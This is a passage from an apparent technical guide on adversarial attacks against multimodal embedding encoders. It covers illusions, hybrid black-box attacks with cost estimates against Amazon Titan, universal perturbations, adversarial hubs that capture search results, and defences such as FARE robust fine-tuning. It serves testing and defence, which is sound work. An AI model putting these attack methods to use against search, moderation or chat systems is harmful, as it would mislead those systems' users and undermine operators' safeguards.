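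The search succeeded on 98% of images against ImageBind, with an average of 18,942 queries per image. Against AudioCLIP, it succeeded on every image, with an average of 4,112 queries. Each search stopped as soon as the classifier chose the target, so these counts underestimate the number of queries needed to mislead an image generator.

Search systems are also harder to attack without access to the encoder's weights when the attacker can't predict the exact query. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran Square Attack with fixed limits and tested the altered images on wordings that the attack hadn't used. Each cell gives the success rate on ImageBind with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

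| Test and attack | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification, one target text | 33% | 60% |
| ImageNet classification, several target texts | 35% | 64% |
| MS COCO search (R@1), one target text | 8% | 12% |
| MS COCO search (R@1), several target texts | 21% | 42% |

Doubling the number of queries nearly doubled the success of one-target illusions in classification but added only 4 percentage points in search. Class prompts for one concept are similar to each other, while people's search queries vary much more. The stronger attack averages the similarity over many texts about the same concept, typically 50 captions for search and 10 prompts for classification. This takes almost no extra work, because the attacker embeds those texts only once. Testers who measure success only on the exact text used in the attack will overestimate how well one-target illusions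 work in a real search system. They will also underestimate the threat if they never try the attack with several texts.

### The hybrid attack and the test on Amazon's Titan

Even if an illusion made on surrogate encoders doesn't fool the target encoder, its embedding may be closer to the chosen concept than the original image's, which gives the hybrid attack's random search a better starting point. Zhang and colleagues used the hybrid to attack Titan, Amazon's proprietary multimodal embedding, on a sample of 50 images with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The results are for a 2024-era service, and the costs below use its price at the time, $0.00006 per image query.

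| Route | Success in classification | Average similarity to the target | Average queries per image | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer alone | 3% | no figure | 0 | $0 |
| Queries alone | 30% | 0.402 | 20,919 | $1.26 |
| Hybrid | 42% | 0.422 | 18,019 | $1.08 |

With only 50 images, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 19% to 44% for queries alone and 29% to 56% for the hybrid, so the hybrid's advantage is plausible but not established. The 3% figure for transfer can't come from the same 50 images counted in the same way, because 3% of 50 is 1.5 images. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that Titan is at least partly based on CLIP or that the hybrid also works beyond related spaces. Because so few illusions transferred directly, the test doesn't strongly support either explanation.

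Titan's organic alignment was 0.465, so these illusions were on average less similar to their targets than true matches were, whereas white-box illusions on ImageBind were more similar. In a gallery that holds a good match for the query, the Titan illusions would often not rank first, so the 42% is not an estimate of R@1 in a search system built on Titan.

The cost of the hybrid follows from multiplying 18,019 queries by $0.00006, which gives $1.08 per image or $108.11 per 100 images. If this average covers every image, failures included, each successful illusion cost $1.08 / 0.42, or about $2.57. But the average can't include failed searches that ran to the stated limit of 100,000 queries. With 58% of the images failing, those searches alone would have raised it to at least 58,000. Either the failed searches stopped early or the average leaves them out. If it leaves them out and they did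 run to the limit, the real average is

0.42 × 18,019 + 0.58 × 100,000 ≈ 65,600 queries per image

This comes to $3.93 per image and $9.37 per success. The same calculation for queries alone gives $4.58 per image and $15.26 per success. Even the higher estimates are small sums for an attacker who needs only one image. For a tester, 100 images at this price would cost at most $600, if every search runs to the limit. Prices differ widely between services. Zhang and colleagues cite $0.0025 per image for a Google embedding, and 18,019 queries at that price would cost about $45.

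### One perturbation for many encoders

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. ("Universal" has a different meaning for adversarial hubs, where one image is meant to match all queries.) The attacker computes the pattern once, in advance, and needs no further optimization for each image. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed such patterns using up to 64 open CLIP encoders as surrogates and tested the patterns on nine other encoders at a budget of 12/255.

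For an untargeted pattern, the optimization lowers the similarity between each image's embeddings before and after the pattern is applied. For a targeted one, it raises the similarity to a text the attacker chooses. Computing gradients on all surrogates at every step would be slow, so X-Transfer uses only a few at a time. It favors the encoders that the current pattern fools least, with a bonus for those it has rarely used. With a pool of 16 encoders, using one per step took 0.3 GPU-days, compared with 8 for using all 16, and had comparable success.

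The size of the pool mattered more than the method of choosing from it. The average untargeted success rate across eight classification datasets was 48.4% with one surrogate, 69.2% with a pool of 16, 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64. Choosing encoders at random from the pool of 16 still gave 66.9%. Patterns computed on MS COCO instead of ImageNet averaged 65.4%, so the choice of training images also mattered less than moving from one surrogate to many.

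These results are better evidence of transfer to unfamiliar encoders than the ImageBind table, but four of the nine test encoders shared a model family and training data with a surrogate in the largest pool. For example, the test set included the SigLIP version of ViT-B/16, and the pool included a larger SigLIP model. OpenAI trained the other five on a dataset that none of the surrogates had used. X-Transfer outperformed the earlier universal attacks on all nine, so its advantage doesn't depend on shared training data.

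Architecture also affected transfer. Patterns made on ResNets worked poorly against ViTs, while patterns made on ViTs could also disrupt ResNets. This is consistent with the 0% that ViT illusions scored against OpenCLIP's ResNet-50, because Huang and colleagues measured untargeted success in this comparison. An image that fails to match the attacker's label on a second encoder may still stop matching its correct label. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that transfer remains limited in some scenarios, particularly at low perturbation budgets.

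### Targeted and untargeted success

X-Transfer measures untargeted and targeted success differently, and a tester can easily confuse the two. The untargeted rate is the relative loss of accuracy, (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy. The targeted rate is the share of all images that the encoder matches to the attacker's text, which Huang and colleagues added to the labels as an extra class. With the largest pool, the average is 75.6% for untargeted patterns and 80.4% for targeted ones, but because the measures differ, the higher targeted average doesn't mean that causing a chosen wrong answer is easier than causing any wrong answer.

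On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, an encoder that guesses at random is still right 10% of the time. If an attack reduces an encoder with 90% clean accuracy to random guessing, the untargeted rate is (90 − 10) / 90, or 89%. X-Transfer's untargeted pattern scored 87.6%, close to this limit, while its targeted patterns reached 100%. A tester should therefore report the raw accuracy before and after the attack next to any untargeted rate.

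In a search system, an untargeted change can make a genuine item disappear from the results for its own subject. Planting an item in the results for another subject requires a targeted change, and a high success rate in classification doesn't guarantee a high rank in search. When Huang and colleagues added a targeted pattern to one of 3,900 MS COCO images and searched for the target text, the altered image ranked about 168th on average. This average covers nine encoders and ten target texts, so the image may have ranked much higher for some combinations, but it gives no reason to expect that a universal pattern will usually reach the first page of results.

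Huang and colleagues have released their patterns as an open collection, X-TransferBench. Adding a few of them to a sample of the system's own images is an easy first test, since it needs no optimization and only one query per altered image.

### Commercial models since 2025

A limited search found no published test of adversarial illusions against a commercial multimodal embedding released in 2025 or 2026. Two related papers test proprietary embedding models against other attacks. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) includes embeddings from Gemini and Cohere, but its attacks try to recover an image's content from its vector. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) attacks several embedding models, including proprietary ones, by inserting adversarial words into text. Its test across images and text used OpenCLIP.

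Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered images using three CLIP surrogates and submitted them to ten commercial chat models that accept images. Their method, O-Attack, succeeded in 77.1% of cases on average. Earlier attacks mostly aligned the surrogate's final output with the target. But Nie and colleagues compared how different networks arrange the same 1,000 image-caption pairs and found that a surrogate and a target model were not always most similar at the final layer. O-Attack therefore optimizes the image against several late layers together. It also randomly disables parts of the surrogates during optimization and penalizes perturbations that work much better on one surrogate than on another.

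These results suggest that illusions made on CLIP can work on vision encoders whose origin the attacker doesn't know, but they don't measure the success rate against embedding services. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) divides an attack on a chat model into two steps. The perturbation must first change the output of the hidden vision encoder, and that change must then change the language model's answer. Embedding search involves only the first step, so it might be easier to attack. However, a company's embedding service may not use the same vision encoder as its chat model.

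### When an attack fails

A failed attack may mean that the encoder is robust or only that the attack was weak. Using the same surrogates against GPT-5.4, Nie and colleagues found that an earlier method, M-Attack, succeeded 29.1% of the time and O-Attack 77.2%. A tester who had tried only M-Attack would have underestimated the risk by more than half. Similarly, illusions made on AudioCLIP or on OpenCLIP's ResNet-50 never fooled ImageBind, but white-box illusions at the same budget always did.

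Failed attacks on newer embedding models are hard to interpret. In *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025), a white-box attack created a single image that a system using a large CLIP model ranked first for every query. The same attack never put its image first with ColPali, a model for searching document pages, or with GME, one of the newer single-network models, although the image sometimes reached the top five. The paper describes these two models as robust. They may be, but an optimization that works on CLIP isn't necessarily a strong attack on a different kind of network. The paper also notes that it is difficult to find one image that matches all queries in these spaces.

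Before attacking the closed encoder, a tester can check the attack's strength by running all of it on a control, an open encoder that is unrelated to the surrogates and that white-box illusions are known to fool. If the attack fails on the control, its failure on the closed encoder is no evidence of robustness. If it succeeds on the control and fails on the closed encoder, that is some evidence of robustness, limited by the sample size. Zero successes on 50 images, the size of the Titan test, are compatible with a true success rate of about 7%.

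## Finding what fails when one encoder serves many components

Once an attack succeeds against an encoder, a tester has to find out which parts of the system it affects. Search, classification and generation can all use the same embedding, so an attacker who controls that embedding doesn't need to know which of them will use it.

### Listing the components

An operator should list components by starting from the encoder rather than from the product's visible features. They can look for every program that loads the encoder's checkpoint or reads from its vector database, including background jobs such as duplicate removal. For each program, they should record the exact checkpoint, who can supply inputs and what the program does with the embedding.

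| Component | Use of the embedding | Possible effect of an illusion | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Ranks stored items for a query | An item appears under the wrong subject | R@k for the planted item |
| Classification | Picks the nearest label | The attacker chooses the label | Share of inputs given that label |
| Generation | Produces text or images from the vector | The output shows the attacker's concept | Share of outputs that show it |
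| Recommendation | Finds items near those a user liked | The wrong users receive an item | Share of test profiles that receive it |
| Moderation | Compares an item with banned concepts | A harmful item passes or a harmless one doesn't | Both error rates at the threshold in use |

Zhang and colleagues mention recommendation and harmful-content detection as targets for illusions, but measured only classification, retrieval and generation. The list should also include components that use the encoder's output indirectly. A text filter that reads generated captions doesn't call the encoder, but if a caption describes the attacker's concept, the filter judges the wrong content.

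The attacker's target can be in a modality that the component doesn't accept. Zhang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an accessibility tool that takes images and produces spoken descriptions. The attacker writes a text, embeds it with the public text encoder on their own computer, and alters a photograph until its embedding is close to the text's. The tool's spoken description of the photograph then follows the text. Checking text inputs would not help, because the tool receives only the photograph.

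### What generators produce from an illusion

To test image generation, Zhang and colleagues used BindDiffusion, which turns ImageBind embeddings into pictures. They perturbed photographs at a budget of 16/255, then ran a separate image classifier on the photographs and the generated pictures. Each cell shows how often the label was the classifier's first choice and how often it was in the top five.

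| Picture | Original label | Attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged photograph | 85% / 99% | 0% / 0% |
| Illusion | 77% / 95% | 0% / 0% |
| Generated from the unchanged photograph | 42% / 64% | 0% / 2% |
| Generated from the illusion | 0% / 1% | 64% / 92% |

The attack replaced the original subject almost completely. However, BindDiffusion is a weak generator even on unchanged photographs, where the original label was the classifier's first choice for fewer than half of the generated pictures. That score should be near 100%, because Zhang and colleagues state that they used only photographs from which BindDiffusion had generated correctly classified pictures. They don't explain the discrepancy, though the generator may have produced different pictures in a second run.

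Illusions also led to the intended label more often (64%) than unchanged photographs led to their own labels (42%). A likely reason is that an illusion's embedding lies close to that of a short phrase naming one object, while a photograph's embedding also reflects the background and other details.

For text generation, the researchers used PandaGPT, a language model that takes ImageBind embeddings. They aligned thermal images with the text "A criminal with a gun", asked PandaGPT what was in the image and had GPT-4o judge whether the answer described anything unsafe. The paper's table lists 68% of answers for the illusions as unsafe and 32% as safe, but its body text gives 64% as unsafe. None of the answers for unchanged images were unsafe.

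PandaGPT works poorly with ImageBind's thermal embeddings, so the researchers passed the thermal images through the encoder for ordinary color images. The result is therefore evidence about the color-image encoder and doesn't show that attacking the thermal encoder would steer a language model. The clean baseline is also weak because a safe answer can still describe the image wrongly, and the researchers give no accuracy for PandaGPT's descriptions of unchanged images. Likewise, an unsafe answer need not mention a criminal or a gun.

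White-box illusions at the same budget always fooled ImageBind's classifier but steered BindDiffusion to the intended label less often. These results support a weaker claim than the abstract for a talk by Tingwei Zhang, the lead researcher, which says that illusions "compromise any downstream tasks" (UMass, 2025). Zhang and colleagues report each task separately, so their rates don't measure how often one altered input misleads several components at once. A tester can measure this by sending the same altered inputs to every component on the list.

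### Attacks made without knowledge of the task

Attacks that ignore the downstream task predate the work on illusions. *AdvCLIP* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who has the public encoder but doesn't know what its users built on it or what data they used. It trains a generator network to produce one visible patch that disrupts both image-text retrieval and classification when pasted onto any image. The attack is untargeted.

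Zhou and colleagues point out that fooling one component may leave another unaffected. An altered picture of a dog can move far enough from other dog pictures in the embedding space that a classifier labels it a cat, while search still matches it to texts about dogs. Their patch therefore pushes an image's embedding away from both its original position and the matching text, and also changes which images are neighbors. They try to move the image well beyond the boundary of its class, in case a user trains a new final layer that shifts the boundary.

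Later attacks extend the result to more tasks. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) covers captioning, depth estimation and segmentation as well as classification and retrieval, and reports that a single attack affects all the tasks that share a backbone. The attack's success rate for image retrieval with CLIP was about 99% on two datasets. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) attacks the encoder of SAM, a segmentation model, and tests the resulting images on systems that detect shadows or extract road networks. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) tested ten pretrained image encoders. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 10.21% for all ten, roughly what a classifier would score by putting every image in the same class.

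The attack can also start from a component instead of the encoder. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which join the same CLIP image encoder to different language models. They attacked each complete system at 4/255 and gave the resulting images to the other. LLaVA's caption score fell from 115.5 to 25.5 on images made against OpenFlamingo, and OpenFlamingo's fell from 79.7 to 8.3 on images made against LLaVA. This is strong evidence for a shared weakness, because the systems also differ in the parts that connect vision to language. Direct attacks lowered the scores further, to 3.1 for LLaVA and 1.1 for OpenFlamingo, so a test on one component can underestimate the damage to another.

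Most of this evidence concerns images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates the experiments in 65 works, of which 58 involved images or video and only 9 involved audio. Operators whose components share an audio encoder will have to rely more on their own tests.

### How few encoders the models use

The shared weakness can extend beyond one operator's system if many developers use the same encoder. Xiao's *Vision Encoders in Vision-Language Models* lists the encoders of vision-language models released up to December 2025. Of the 64 entries in its main table, 12 use encoders from the OpenAI CLIP family and 17 use SigLIP (Google's variant of CLIP) or its successor, SigLIP 2. Together, these make up 45% of the entries.

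The table also shows a shift away from OpenAI's CLIP over time. None of its 21 entries from 2025 use an encoder from that family, while eight use SigLIP or SigLIP 2. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) describes CLIP-type encoders as the most common but reports that many later models adopted SigLIP. Performance may explain the shift. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranked encoders paired with language models, and versions of SigLIP 2 took the first six places, while OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 placed no higher than 25th.

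These counts are only a rough guide to deployed systems. Xiao, who works at Jina AI, a developer of such models, claims that CLIP variants still dominate production systems, but the table counts models, not how widely each is used, and omits the leading closed chat models. It also groups 16 entries as custom or proprietary encoders, although some of these were built from known encoders. Xiaomi based MiMo-VL's encoder on Qwen2.5's, and Zhipu AI started GLM-4.5V's from an Apple encoder.

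Model names are not enough to identify shared weights. Xiao lists Gemma 3's encoder as SigLIP 2 in the text but as SigLIP in the table. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) names SigLIP 2 as the encoder in Gemma and Qwen but doesn't make clear which versions share a checkpoint. Some developers also fine-tune the encoder inside their own model, which changes its weights. Even with identical weights, two components may use different outputs from the encoder. A search system usually stores one vector per image, whereas a chat model such as LLaVA receives a sequence of vectors for patches of the image. An illusion that moves the single vector may affect the patch vectors much less, so both components need testing.

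### When a second encoder helps

A component is less exposed if it examines the original input with its own model. In the BindDiffusion test, the separate classifier never ranked the attacker's label among its top five for any illusion, so a moderation tool that used this classifier would have differed from ImageBind on that label every time. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues tested two checks that act before or at the shared encoder: JPEG compression and a comparison of each input with altered copies of itself. An attack adapted to JPEG got past both, which exposes every component downstream.

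Whether a second encoder helps depends on how the system combines the two scores. ImageBind gives an average similarity of 0.29 to true matches and 0.96 to illusions at 16/255, while an unchanged photograph has a similarity of 0.09 to a random label. Suppose a second encoder scores on the same scale and is unaffected by the perturbation. Averaging the two scores gives the illusion (0.96 + 0.09) / 2, or about 0.52, which still outranks a true match. Using the lower score gives the illusion 0.09, so it fails. Real encoders have different scales, so an operator has to calibrate each one on true matches before comparing their scores.

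Requiring two encoders to agree also rejects some correct answers. If each encoder picks the right label for 67% of clean images, as ImageBind did in the illusion test, both are right for at most 67% and possibly for as few as 34%. The figure depends on how often they make mistakes on the same images.

The second encoder should differ from the first in more than size. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026) selected encoders that differed in training objective, architecture, developer, and training data, because agreement between variants of one model could reflect shared biases. That study didn't test robustness, but its criteria are a reasonable starting point. These differences will mainly stop an attacker who doesn't know about the second encoder. An attacker who has both encoders, or a model closely related to each, can optimize one image against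 them together, as the transfer tests with two surrogates showed.

Several vision-language models already contain more than one encoder, but they combine the features to improve accuracy and don't check whether the encoders agree. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Encoder Accumulation*, note that developers lack tools to understand how encoders interact when trained together. A tester of such a model should attack each encoder alone and then all of them together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *C Scope*, found that adding encoders brings diminishing gains and multiplies the computation required. Their alternative selects one specialized encoder for each image-text pair. This saves computation, but the answer then depends on the selected encoder, and the system still doesn't check it against another one.

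### Making the shared encoder robust

A repair to a shared encoder, like an attack on it, can affect every component that uses it. The usual repair is adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the encoder further on perturbed inputs. TeCoA, an early method for CLIP, trained the image encoder to match perturbed ImageNet photographs to their correct class labels. This improved robustness but distorted the embeddings of concepts outside ImageNet. TeCoA also constrained only the direction of an embedding, although some language models that use CLIP also depend on the embedding's length.

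Schlarmann and colleagues addressed both problems with FARE, which needs neither labels nor the text encoder. They kept a frozen copy of the original encoder, f₀, and trained a new encoder f to minimize

L(x) = max ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖², taken over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

In each step, projected gradient descent finds a perturbation that moves the new encoder's embedding far from the original one, and training then pulls it back. Two passes over ImageNet were enough, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. Because clean images keep nearly the same embeddings, the researchers could put the new encoder into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo without retraining either system.

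The number after each method below is the budget used in training, in units of 1/255. The zero-shot columns give average accuracy on 13 datasets other than ImageNet. The LLaVA columns average captioning and question-answering scores, so their values are not percentages.

| Image encoder | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 2/255 | Zero-shot, 4/255 | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
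| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA-2 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 61.6 | 19.0 |
| FARE-2 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 71.1 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA-4 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 55.2 | 24.0 |
| FARE-4 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 65.0 | 26.3 |

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is its higher clean accuracy. FARE-4 leads TeCoA-4 by only half a point in zero-shot robustness at 4/255, and almost all of that lead comes from PCAM, a set of tissue images with only two classes, where FARE-4 scores about 50% with or without an attack. Without PCAM, FARE-4 averages 31.0% and TeCoA-4 averages 30.9%, a negligible difference.

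Losses on some subjects are also much larger than the average. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% with the original CLIP to 25.4% with FARE-2 and 18.3% with FARE-4. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), which uses FARE for models that predict the results of actions, found that training on task-specific data worked better than training on a general dataset such as ImageNet. An operator with specialized images should try training on them too and compare the clean accuracy.

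FARE also stopped most targeted attacks on LLaVA. With the original CLIP, a 10,000-iteration attack made LLaVA produce the attacker's exact text for all 150 image-text combinations, even at 2/255. At 4/255, it succeeded in 2% of cases with FARE-2 and in none with FARE-4, although the true success rate against FARE-4 could still be up to about 2.4%. Producing an exact text is also harder than moving an image near a concept, so these results don't establish that search would be safe.

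Replacing the encoder in a search system requires more care. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that the change in an image's cosine similarity to any text is at most

2‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖ / max(‖f(x)‖, ‖f₀(x)‖)

If the new embedding differs from the old one by 10% of its length, the theorem allows a change of up to 0.2. That is about as large as the average difference between true and random labels in ImageBind, so the theorem alone can't guarantee that search results stay in order. The operator has to remeasure R@k for genuine items and re-embed the gallery, because an illusion already in the database keeps its old vector until the new encoder processes the image.

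### Later forms of robust training

Several successors use text in training again. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) proposes guiding the image encoder with better text than TeCoA's fixed class phrases. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) trains the encoder with varied descriptions of each class. Its two versions exceeded FARE's average zero-shot robustness by 15.9 and 17.5 percentage points at 1/255, but FARE had the highest clean accuracy.

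*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains on perturbed web images and their texts, much like CLIP's original training data. With CLIP ViT-B/16, accuracy averaged 56.1% on clean images, 35.1% under projected gradient descent and 33.6% under the stronger AutoAttack, with both attacks at 1/255. The same type of loss did not help when the training images came from ImageNet, so the data seems to matter as much as the loss. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains several robust encoders and combines their weights into one. These results are not directly comparable with FARE's figures at 4/255, because the budgets and encoders differ.

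Robust training of the image encoder alone leaves the other inputs to a shared space unprotected. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP's text encoder needs robust training too. Lu developed a version of robust training for LanguageBind, which handles more modalities. Liao and colleagues instead kept the encoders of ImageBind and similar models frozen and trained small networks to correct their outputs. This makes the repair easier to install, but any component that still uses the original embedding remains exposed, which is another reason to keep a complete list of components.

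### Why no single distance bound is enough

Scores such as FARE's come from particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them. Certified robustness would instead provide a proof. For an encoder, it would guarantee that any two inputs within a distance r of each other have embeddings within a distance γ. Zhang and colleagues argue that no choice of r can work for all images:

1. If r is too small, an attacker can use a larger perturbation that still looks harmless.
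2. If r is too large, the guarantee also covers pairs of images with different content, and the encoder must treat them as similar.
3. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, they show a change larger than 0.3 that leaves an image recognizable and a change smaller than 0.3 that alters what it shows.
4. A bound of 0.3 or less therefore misses the first change, while a larger bound wrongly covers the second.

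The argument extends one that Tramèr and colleagues made for image classifiers in 2020. It is convincing against a bound meant to separate every illusion from every real change of content, but it applies much less to small perturbation budgets. A budget of 0.3 is almost five times the usual 16/255, and few real changes of content leave every pixel within 4/255 of its original value. An encoder that resists changes that small can still force an attacker to make larger, more visible ones.

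Zhang and colleagues also expected adversarial training to reduce accuracy on downstream tasks significantly. FARE did so on satellite images. On average, however, FARE-2 lost only 6 points of clean accuracy and raised accuracy under attack at 2/255 from 0% to 43%, a trade-off many operators would accept.

Another objection is that if γ, the permitted movement of the embedding, were small enough to prevent false matches, it would also forbid harmless changes. In ImageBind, a photograph's embedding is on average 85 degrees from a random label's and 73 degrees from its own label's, so a certificate would have to limit movement to about 12 degrees to keep false matches from equaling true ones. JPEG compression alone moves the embedding about 28 degrees (an average cosine of 0.88 with the original). Harmless changes rarely cause a false match because they mostly don't move the embedding toward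 the attacker's target, but the certificate would limit movement in every direction.

A certificate for one classifier would avoid part of this problem because it would only have to guarantee that the label stays the same, but it would not protect the other components that use the encoder. Zhang and colleagues knew of no multimodal embedding with certified robustness.

In practice, robustness therefore has to be judged by measurement, but the published measurements are incomplete for search systems. FARE's main tests used perturbations of at most 4/255, whereas the standard illusions use 16/255. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* found that most attacks on robust CLIP encoders succeeded again at 8/255. Before relying on such an encoder, an operator should make new illusions against it at 8/255 and 16/255 and compare their similarity to the target with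 the same encoder's organic alignment.

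## Measuring how many searches one planted item can capture

An illusion aims at one concept, but a gallery receives thousands of different queries. The harm one planted item can do depends on how many of those queries it ranks high for. This count needs a baseline, because some unmanipulated items also appear in far more result lists than others.

### Natural hubs

For an item x, let Nₖ(x) be the number of queries that have x among their k nearest neighbors. Each query gives out exactly k places, so the average of Nₖ depends only on the number of queries and items. With 25,000 captions as queries and 5,000 images in the gallery, an image ranks first five times on average, whatever the encoder. Encoders differ in how unevenly they distribute the places. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, measured this with the skewness of the counts,

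S = E[(Nₖ − μ)³] / σ³

where μ is the mean of Nₖ and σ its standard deviation. If five items rank first for 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 queries, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 2 and the skewness is 1.5. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0.

Skewness grows with the number of dimensions. Radovanović and colleagues drew 10,000 random points with uniformly distributed coordinates and counted how often each was among another point's five nearest neighbors. The skewness of these counts was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100. With normally distributed coordinates, it reached 19.2 in 100 dimensions.

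This happens because a point near the center of the data is, on average, closer to all other points. If d coordinates are independent and normal with variance 1, a point at distance r from the mean has an average squared distance of r² + d from the others. In three dimensions this hardly affects neighbor lists, because a point's nearest neighbors lie right beside it wherever it is. In 100 dimensions, even near neighbors are almost as far away as everything else. Distances from a typical point to the others average about 14.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. A point whose distance from the mean is two standard deviations below average is about 13.2 from the others on average, which is close enough to put it in many lists. In the uniform data, the rank correlation between distance from the mean and N₅ was −0.02 in 3 dimensions and −0.87 in 100.

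Across 50 real datasets, skewness correlated more strongly with the estimated number of independent directions in which the data vary (0.80) than with the number of coordinates (0.62). An embedding's 1,024 coordinates therefore don't by themselves determine how strong the hubs are. Real data also form clusters, and hubs tend to lie near the center of their own cluster. Normally distributed points centered on the origin and compared by cosine produced no marked hubs, as no direction is more central than another. ImageBind's caption embeddings aren't centered this way, since two random captions have a clearly positive cosine on average.

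Each result list has a fixed number of places, so hubs push other items out. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2022), in *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks*, studied 5,000 songs from the FM4 Soundpark, an Austrian music site that recommends the five nearest songs to each one. They counted 202 hubs, defined as songs in at least 25 lists. The most frequently recommended song was in 393 lists, while a third of the catalogue was in none. An operator should record the same figures for the clean gallery before planting an item.

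### Making an adversarial hub

Zhang and colleagues turn an ordinary image or recording into a hub by moving it toward the center of the queries. A test on one's own system takes four steps:

1. Collect about 100 queries like those that users send, and embed them.
2. Scale each embedding to length 1 and average them. The result is the centroid, c.
3. Choose any item and find the perturbation δ within the budget that maximizes cos(f(x + δ), c).
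4. Add the altered item to the gallery, run a much larger set of queries and count how often the item appears in the top k.

The attacker doesn't need to know what else is in the gallery. Optimizing a hub takes no more computation than optimizing an illusion, because the attacker reduces the 100 queries to a single target vector. Zhang and colleagues made 100 hubs for each experiment, each from a randomly chosen gallery item, and reported averages.

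### Why the centroid works

The average similarity between a hub embedding h of length 1 and n query embeddings qᵢ of length 1 is

(1/n) Σᵢ h · qᵢ = h · c ≤ ‖c‖

The two sides are equal when h points in the same direction as c. The best possible hub's average similarity to the queries therefore equals the centroid's length. The square of that length is the average dot product over all pairs of queries, so for a large set the length is close to the square root of the average similarity between queries. For ImageBind's captions, this gives √0.219, or 0.468. Zhang and colleagues report 0.454, and sampling could explain the small difference.

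The actual hubs reached an average similarity of 0.392 to the captions. Dividing by 0.454 gives a cosine of about 0.86 between the hub and the centroid. This lies between the alignments of the short and long illusion attacks, as expected for hubs made with 1,000 iterations. An image and its true caption have an average similarity of 0.311, so the hub is, on average, closer to a caption than the caption's own photograph is.

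The same geometry explains why so few queries are enough. Let s be the average similarity between queries. A hub that points exactly at the centroid of n sampled queries has an average similarity to new queries of about

s / √(s + (1 − s)/n)

With s = 0.219, this is 0.40 for 10 queries, 0.460 for 100 and 0.467 for 1,000. The value for 100 queries is 98% of the value for an unlimited sample. In the experiments, the share of searches in which the hub ranked first also leveled off with 100 queries, at about 85%.

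The choice of center matters little as long as it averages over many queries. The centroid gave an R@1 of 85.1%, the geometric median 85.3% and a trimmed centroid 84.0%. The medoid, which is the sampled query closest to the rest, gave only 11.8%, because a hub aimed at a single query takes on that query's specific content.

### Results for text queries

Each percentage for hubs is an average over 100 hubs, with a budget of 16/255 for images and 0.05 for sounds.

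| Search and gallery | Encoder | Correct item, clean R@1 | Hub R@1 | Hub R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image, 5,000 images | ImageBind | 48.4% | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| | OpenCLIP ViT | 48.5% | 84.4% | 98.9% |
| | OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 28.3% | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| | AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 62.0% | 87.5% |
| Text to audio, 816 recordings | ImageBind | 10.6% | 52.2% | 81.3% |
| | AudioCLIP | 6.2% | 58.0% | 85.8% |
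| Image to image, 200 bird photographs | ImageBind | 59.2% | 5.5% | 87.7% |
| | OpenCLIP ViT | 59.5% | 4.1% | 90.7% |
| | OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 22.0% | 20.0% | 77.7% |
| | AudioCLIP | 12.1% | 13.3% | 66.7% |

On MS COCO with ImageBind, an adversarial hub ranked first for an average of 21,136 of the 25,000 captions. The strongest natural hub ranked first for 102, about 20 times the average for an image but less than a two-hundredth of the adversarial figure. (The 21,136 corresponds to 84.5%, not 85.1%, so it may come from a separate set of runs.)

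After the hub was added, R@1 for the correct image fell from 48.4% to 10.9%. The hub had therefore displaced the correct image in 37.5% of all searches and a wrong image in another 47.6%. It captured 77% of the searches that had worked and 92% of those that had already failed, so a high-scoring correct image made capture only somewhat less likely.

The standard deviation across hubs was 3 percentage points for ImageBind but 19 for AudioCLIP, so testing a single AudioCLIP hub could easily give a result far from the average. Testing several hubs, made from different items and different samples of queries, gives a better estimate.

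Increasing the perturbation budget has diminishing returns. With ImageBind, R@1 was 62.8% at 8/255, 85.1% at 16/255, 90.5% at 32/255 and 91.5% at 64/255. At the larger budgets, the limit is probably the centroid itself, because some queries have a genuine match that scores higher than a hub placed exactly at the centroid would.

### Why image queries are harder to capture

When the queries are also images, the hub rarely ranks first. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the modality gap. An altered image that crosses the gap has an advantage over genuine images when the queries are text, but there is no gap to cross when the queries are images, and two random images already have an average similarity of 0.292.

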